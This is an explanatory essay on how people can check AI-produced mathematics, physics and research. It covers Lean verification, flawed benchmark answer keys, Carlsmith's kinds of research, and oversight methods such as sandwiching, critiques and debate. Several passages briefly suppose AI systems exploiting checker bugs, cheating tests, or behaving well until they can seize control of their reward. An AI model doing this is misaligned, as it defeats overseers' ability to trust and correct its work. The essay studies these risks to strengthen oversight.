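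A day after the release, volunteers certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
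3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them. Lean had a bug of this kind earlier in 2026, and an AI system might exploit such a bug to get a proof accepted. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an exported file that could not execute code, in case the original contained malicious code.

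No person had to judge the 17 million lines, but people did have to read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, shows how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version that says "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" looks right and compiles. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

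That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and someone would eventually look into why the proofs failed. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the conditions, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. The other checkers would accept it too, and only a reader who knew what the author meant would see the problem.

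The amount people have to read varies enormously. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and the formal statement of that result takes nine lines. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Xena reports that the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly for objects that Mathlib does not yet include. An AI system generated the library containing these definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since most errors in the definitions would have made it false.

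### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Reading the manuscripts takes people far longer. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and 63% of the 372, or about 234, were fully solved.

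About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers without it within a day of their release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more papers that had needed repairs by October 10, and they consider this normal for advanced mathematics.

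The three withdrawals are only weak evidence that Lean catches errors. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code, but the withdrawals all had the same cause, so they count as one mistake, and a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would have a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code. A better reason to trust the papers with Lean code is that a sign error in a formal proof would normally stop it from compiling.

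A valid Lean file may not prove the paper's main theorem. Xena found about 38 results, out of the 290 with Lean code, whose code did not state that theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a program that counted compiled files would still have counted about 38 results that nobody had formally checked.

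The manuscripts also illustrate the difference between measuring a system's ability and relying on its work. Suppose mathematicians thoroughly check a random sample of 60 of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code and find no errors. The true share of faulty papers is then probably below 5%, which is precise enough to describe how good the model is at mathematics. But a 5% error rate would mean about 20 faulty papers, and the sample does not show which ones, so someone who wants to build on a particular theorem needs that theorem checked.

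### When the experts' answers are wrong

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean for most of their calculations, so a test needs answers worked out by experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas from fluid dynamics to quantum gravity. A typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem requires finding a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, adapting its equations to four dimensions and solving them numerically. This took one of that paper's authors about a day.

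The answer to such a problem is often a formula, which a scoring program may not recognise if the model writes it differently. To avoid using an AI judge, which could make mistakes, Chandra and colleagues gave a value for each quantity in the formula and asked for a number. For example, a question about how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light was changed to ask for the rate at two particular axion masses.

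OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search, at an average cost of $2.33, and 46 without it. Each model made only one attempt per problem, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. The problems can still be used to compare weaker models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved 27.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers thought it had got several more problems wrong. When they asked the contributors to look again, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each case.

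So specialists could recognise their own mistakes once they saw a different answer. This uses experts' time efficiently, because they only reconsider the few problems on which they and the model disagree. But if an expert and a model both copied a wrong formula from a published paper, their answers would agree and nobody would look again. That is a real possibility here, since Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, and some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems. Checking a few randomly chosen agreements as well would show how often this happens.

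*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) found far more errors in existing tests. Physicists, mostly at Yale, reviewed questions that models seemed to get wrong in six physics benchmarks. In three benchmarks based on public exercises, they attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to a faulty question, answer key or scoring program. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, an equal quantity.

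| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol's original score | Score after the experts' corrections | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 → 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 → 49 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 → 54 |

These increases have different causes. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model solved the equivalent of about 96 questions before the review and 91 afterwards, so its percentage rose almost entirely because the review removed 86 questions. The corrected score is fair only if the physicists were right to call those questions flawed. They reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so any faulty question it "solved" stayed in the test, which slightly favours that model.

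The CritPt result does not depend on dropping questions. Before the physicists changed any wording, they wrote their own solutions to 56 of its 70 problems. The model scored 82.6% when graded against these solutions. Even if it had failed all 14 remaining problems, its total would have been 66%, twice the original score. But CritPt's official solutions are private, so Ansari and colleagues could not check their own solutions against them.

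In physics, people do not need to judge every output, because a program can compare numbers. But they need to do more than write the answer key once. These scores became trustworthy only after experts went back and examined a selection of the results.

Chandra and colleagues also point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has chosen a question and turned it into something that can be calculated. In their experience, AI agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. When asked to suggest new problems, agents dwell on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues cannot quantify these impressions, partly because physicists do not fully agree on what makes a problem interesting.

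### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, considers what happens when such agreement is missing. He asks whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what people intend, and argues that this depends heavily on whether people can evaluate the results. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

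In "number go up" research, researchers can tell from a clear measurement whether their work has succeeded. For example, when they train a model to predict internet text, they can check whether its prediction error falls.

In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next. Scientists can't answer these questions with a single number, but they can run further experiments and check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work, and he counts much alignment research as normal science.

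In conceptual research, people can only think about the work and argue about it. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates. People have disagreed about these subjects for a very long time, which makes him doubt how well anyone can evaluate such work. Some alignment research is also conceptual, such as identifying ways an AI system might become dangerous before anyone can test for them. He calls the division highly simplified, and says current models already seem to him better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates.

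An evaluator can also examine how the work was produced. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook, which a reader could assess by checking its contents or by finding out who wrote it and how. People constantly rely on the second kind of evidence, because they can usually assume a colleague is trying to do good work and not just to impress them. That assumption is less safe with an AI system that has learned to earn high marks, so the work itself needs closer checking.

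### Does bad work reveal itself?

One commenter replied that people rarely need to be good examiners, because bad work fails when somebody uses it. A company that hires a poor head of marketing will notice that it has no new customers. Code that passes its tests by cheating does not work, and its users find out. The commenter accepted that bridges and alignment research are exceptions but thought the argument holds for most of the economy.

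The reply extended the argument with an imaginary contract. An investor gives an AI agent $100,000 and promises a reward if the investor can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. Before paying the reward, the investor waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or underhand. The investor can assess the result by checking the account and waiting for the review, without knowing how to judge business plans.

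For many commercial tasks, this is a strong argument against the idea that people must judge every output. But people are still part of the evaluation. The investor decided that money counts as success and fraud does not, and the lawyers and accountants check the agent's work for faults that the balance would not show.

The argument is weaker when failures take a long time to appear. Carlsmith notes that results which arrive slowly are also scarce. If a business plan takes a year to succeed or fail and a company releases a new model every three months, it will have released four newer models by the time it learns how one model's plan turned out. Luck also affects the outcomes, so comparing models requires many plans. If one model's plans succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%, the company would need about 190 finished plans from each to have even a 50% chance of finding a statistically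 significant difference.

Some failures go unnoticed because nobody sees the alternative. A client who receives a mediocre report, for example, does not know what a better one would have recommended. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI tools had made them faster. If people can misjudge the speed of their own work, they will sometimes also misjudge whether an AI system's advice was good.

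An irreversible failure comes too late to serve as a test. Suppose one in 1,000 bridges designed by some method collapses. There is a 90% chance that the first 100 bridges will all stand, so a clean record is weak evidence that the method is safe, and people may die before there is clear evidence that it isn't. Engineers therefore inspect designs before anyone builds them. The reader who wrote the reply similarly worried that an AI system that works for a reward might behave well until it can take control of the reward itself, and that people could not then correct the evaluation.

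### Sandwiching

Some work therefore needs examination before anyone uses it, even if it is too difficult for the available examiners. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that would help them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, trace one way of testing such methods, called sandwiching, to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The name refers to an AI system whose ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. A sandwiching test has four steps:

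1. The researchers choose a task on which the AI system does better than non-experts but worse than experts.
2. Non-experts do the task alone, which gives a starting score.
3. Non-experts do it with the AI system's help but without any contact with experts.
4. Experts, or an answer key that experts have checked, score the results.

The non-experts represent all of humanity in a future where AI systems know more than anyone, and the experts provide the correct answers, which nobody would have in that future.

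Suppose non-experts correctly judge 55 of 100 medical claims alone and 80 with an AI system's help, while experts judge 95 correctly. The help has closed 25 points of the 40-point gap between non-experts and experts. The researchers also need to know the system's score alone. If it is 70, the people and the system did better together than either did separately. If it is 80, the people may have just copied the system's answers, in which case the method would not protect them from the system's mistakes.

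People assisted by an AI system can do worse than the system alone, as members of the public did in the University of Oxford's study of medical chatbots. Access to a capable system does not guarantee good oversight, so researchers have tried to structure the help it gives people.

### AI critiques

One method is to have a second AI system look for mistakes in the first one's work. Elasky and colleagues tested this in 2026 on programming problems and visual puzzles, using AI models in every role. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge saw only the proposer's solution and argument. A program could check every solution by running the code or comparing the puzzle's answer with the correct one.

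Elasky and colleagues did not measure simple accuracy, because a lazy judge can score well on it. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is right 70% of the time. Their measure, macro-F1, first calculates a score for each kind of solution:

F1 = 2 × correct identifications / (2 × correct identifications + false alarms + misses)

The lazy judge gets an F1 of 140 / (140 + 30 + 0) = 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, because it identifies none of them. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.41.

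Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference. These critics were hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to repeat what the critic said instead of checking it.

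Further rounds of argument between the proposer and critic added nothing measurable, so one critique provided most of the benefit with less computation. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues do not know whether the result would hold for work that no program can check. They also summarise older experiments with human judges, in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented flaws.

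### Debate with human judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that an honest debater will expose false arguments the judge would otherwise miss. A single adviser has no opponent to do this. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people in an earlier experiment with single advisers made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

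In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which 507 people answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For one question, participants had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Each participant chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, to see whether debate could correct it.

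Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from a single adviser. Only the first change is statistically significant, but the debate group had more room to improve because it started 10 points lower. Its final score is not high for a question with two possible answers. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8. The experiment is reasonable evidence that debate can shift false beliefs, but 58% accuracy is too low for a supervisor to be much use.

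Combining several people's judgments of the same debate in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results were mixed when AI models replaced the human judges. When not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debate has looked better in experiments where the debaters could read a document that the judge could not see. A debater could then win by quoting the passage that settled the question. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the favourable results come from this artificial arrangement. Quotations may not help a supervisor who can see all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning. The paper proposes that the AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to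 win.

### When no expert is left to score against

All of these experiments needed an answer key. Elasky and colleagues had programs with access to the right solution, Carro and colleagues used established facts, and the proposal for collaborative systems was tested on academic benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. Once an AI system is better than every expert at a task, sandwiching no longer works, because no expert can score the final step.

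Engels and others studied oversight in easier cases in 2025, using four games that included debate and a search for hidden faults in code. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Carlsmith imagines a large team of ordinary crowd workers evaluating a new piece of string theory. Dividing the task into small parts and listening to AI debates would probably not be enough, and string theorists might be in the same position with work far beyond their own. He considers it much easier to evaluate work at the level of the best human experts, which is all his plan for automating alignment research requires at first.

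Statistical correction cannot replace missing expert verdicts, because it treats expert verdicts as the truth. Even when experts are available, it reduces the number of verdicts needed by at most half if the AI judge is no better than the model being evaluated. Evaluators could instead plant errors and count how many the examiners find. Suppose examiners with AI help find 16 of 20 planted errors and also discover eight real ones. If real errors are just as likely to be found, those eight are 80% of the total and two remain. If real errors are half as likely to be found, the eight are only 40% of the total and 12 remain. Evaluators cannot tell which estimate is right without knowing how much harder the real errors are to find than the planted ones.

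Another approach is to test a system on tasks with checkable answers, such as formal proofs and forecasts, and then ask how far its reliability carries over to other work. Carlsmith expects this kind of evidence to become more important as the work gets harder to judge directly. But Chandra and colleagues' experience in physics is a reason for caution, because agents that calculated almost perfectly still seemed poor at choosing which problems were worth calculating.
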